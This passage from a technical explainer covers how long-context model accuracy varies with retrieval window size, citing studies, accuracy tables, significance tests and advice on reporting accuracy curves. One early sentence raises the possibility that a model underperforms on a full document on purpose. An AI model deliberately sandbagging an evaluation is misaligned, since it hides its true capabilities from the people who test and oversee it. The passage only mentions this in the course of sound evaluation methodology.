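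Fine-tuning can also teach a model something new. One way to judge how much it teaches is to train another model on the same task from scratch. Gur, Nachum and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding HTML with Large Language Models*, did this with T5-3B, a Google model, which they trained to identify the purpose of buttons and boxes on shopping websites. A version that had already been trained on a large collection of text needed only 1,000 labelled examples to beat a version trained from scratch on more than 20,000. Much of what the task required must therefore have come from the earlier training. But the comparison doesn't show whether the first version could already do the task or just learned it quickly.

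A snippet test involves no such training. If a model scores higher on snippets than on the full document, that gain cannot show whether it underperformed on the full document unintentionally or on purpose.

### Accuracy at different window sizes

A short window may leave out necessary information, but a long one has the same problems as the full document. Laitenberger and colleagues measured accuracy at six window sizes on 229 multiple-choice questions about documents averaging 184,000 tokens. To fill each window, a search program ranked passages of up to 100 tokens from different parts of the document by relevance and added them until it reached the limit.

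| Window (tokens) | GPT-4o-mini, most relevant first | GPT-4o-mini, original order | GPT-4o, original order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 69.9% | 68.9% | 75.6% |
| 5,000 | 73.9% | 78.9% | 85.9% |
| 10,000 | 76.0% | 84.1% | 90.0% |
| 20,000 | 77.0% | 83.6% | 91.4% |
| 30,000 | 77.8% | 82.5% | 93.1% |
| 40,000 | 77.2% | 81.6% | 91.9% |

With the passages in their original order, GPT-4o-mini did best at 10,000 tokens and the stronger GPT-4o at 30,000. A tester who used only the 1,500-token window would have underestimated each model by at least 15 points.

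The rise and fall make sense if accuracy depends on two things that change in opposite directions. For a window of size *w*,

score(*w*) = *C*(*w*) × *U*(*w*)

where *C* is the chance that the window contains everything the model needs, and *U* is the chance that the model then answers correctly. (This ignores guesses and memory.) As the window grows, *C* rises and *U* usually falls. Take some invented numbers. If a larger window raises *C* from 80% to 90% and lowers *U* from 95% to 90%, the score rises from 76% to 81%. If the next increase raises *C* only to 92% and lowers *U* to 85%, the score falls to 78%.

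*C* often levels off quickly as passages are added. In Feldman and colleagues' best set-up, the search program ranked the right passage first for 80% of questions, in the top five for 97% and in the top ten for 99%. Going from five passages to ten could therefore raise a model's chances by only about 2%. If the extra text made the model 3% less likely to use the right passage, its score would fall.

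The quality of the search affects how many passages give the best accuracy. *Long-Context LLMs Meet RAG* (2024) reports that accuracy rose and then fell as a strong search program added passages, but improved more steadily with a weak one. The weak program was probably still adding passages that the models needed.

Document length also matters. Laitenberger and colleagues found that on shorter texts, averaging 5,800 tokens, GPT-4o kept improving as it was given more text. It scored 90.4% with up to 8,000 tokens of selected passages and 91.2% with the whole text.

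#### Is the peak real?

GPT-4o-mini's rise from 68.9% to 84.1% is too large to be chance. It got about 71 questions wrong with the smallest window and 36 at the peak, so at most 107 answers could have switched between right and wrong. Even if all of them did, McNemar's statistic would still be about 11, above the usual threshold of 3.84.

The later fall to 81.6% is much less certain, because it amounts to only about six questions. If twelve answers switched to wrong and six to right, the statistic would be 1.4. GPT-4o's fall after its peak amounts to about three questions.

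Choosing the best of several snippet sizes can also exaggerate a model's score, because one size may score highest by chance. Gur and colleagues varied how much web-page code each snippet included around a button or box. On one set of examples, accuracy rose from 87.7% with the smallest snippets to 89.3% with somewhat larger ones, then dropped to 75.8% with the largest. On a second set, accuracy also dropped with the largest snippets, but the smallest did best, at 90.3%, compared with 89.2% for the size that did best on the first set.

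To avoid this problem, a tester can choose the best window size using half of the questions and report the score at that size on the other half.

Counting a question as solved if the model answered it correctly at any window size would also be a mistake. With four options and six sizes, a model that guessed independently each time would get at least one right answer on 82% of questions. Counting any success makes more sense for timestamps, which a model is very unlikely to guess correctly.

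#### Reporting the curve

A tester should plot accuracy against window size, using the same questions, prompt and passage order. Doubling the window at each step covers a wide range with few tests, and each window should contain the previous one so that no step removes useful text. The curve should start with the no-evidence score and end with the full-document score, if the document fits in the model's context.

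It also helps to report how often a window contains all the marked evidence. If accuracy is low because evidence is missing, the tester needs a better search or a larger window. If the evidence is there and accuracy is still low, a different prompt or more surrounding context may help.

Some researchers summarise a curve of scores across input lengths by the area under it, which gives an average score. *ATLAS* (2026) does this for 26 models on inputs from 8,000 to a million tokens, and warns that testing only one length can change which model seems better. An average can also hide that the better model depends on length. On a counting task in *100-LongBench* (2025), for example, Llama 3.1-8B did worse than Qwen 2.5-7B on short texts but better on very long ones.

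The area also depends on how the tester spaces the lengths. *Step 3.5 Flash* uses a linear scale, on which an extra thousand tokens counts equally at any length. On that scale, GPT-4o-mini averages 82.0% in Laitenberger and colleagues' test with the passages in their original order. On a logarithmic scale, where each doubling counts equally, it averages 79.4%, because the small windows have more weight. Both averages are lower than the 84.1% the model reached with 10,000 tokens.
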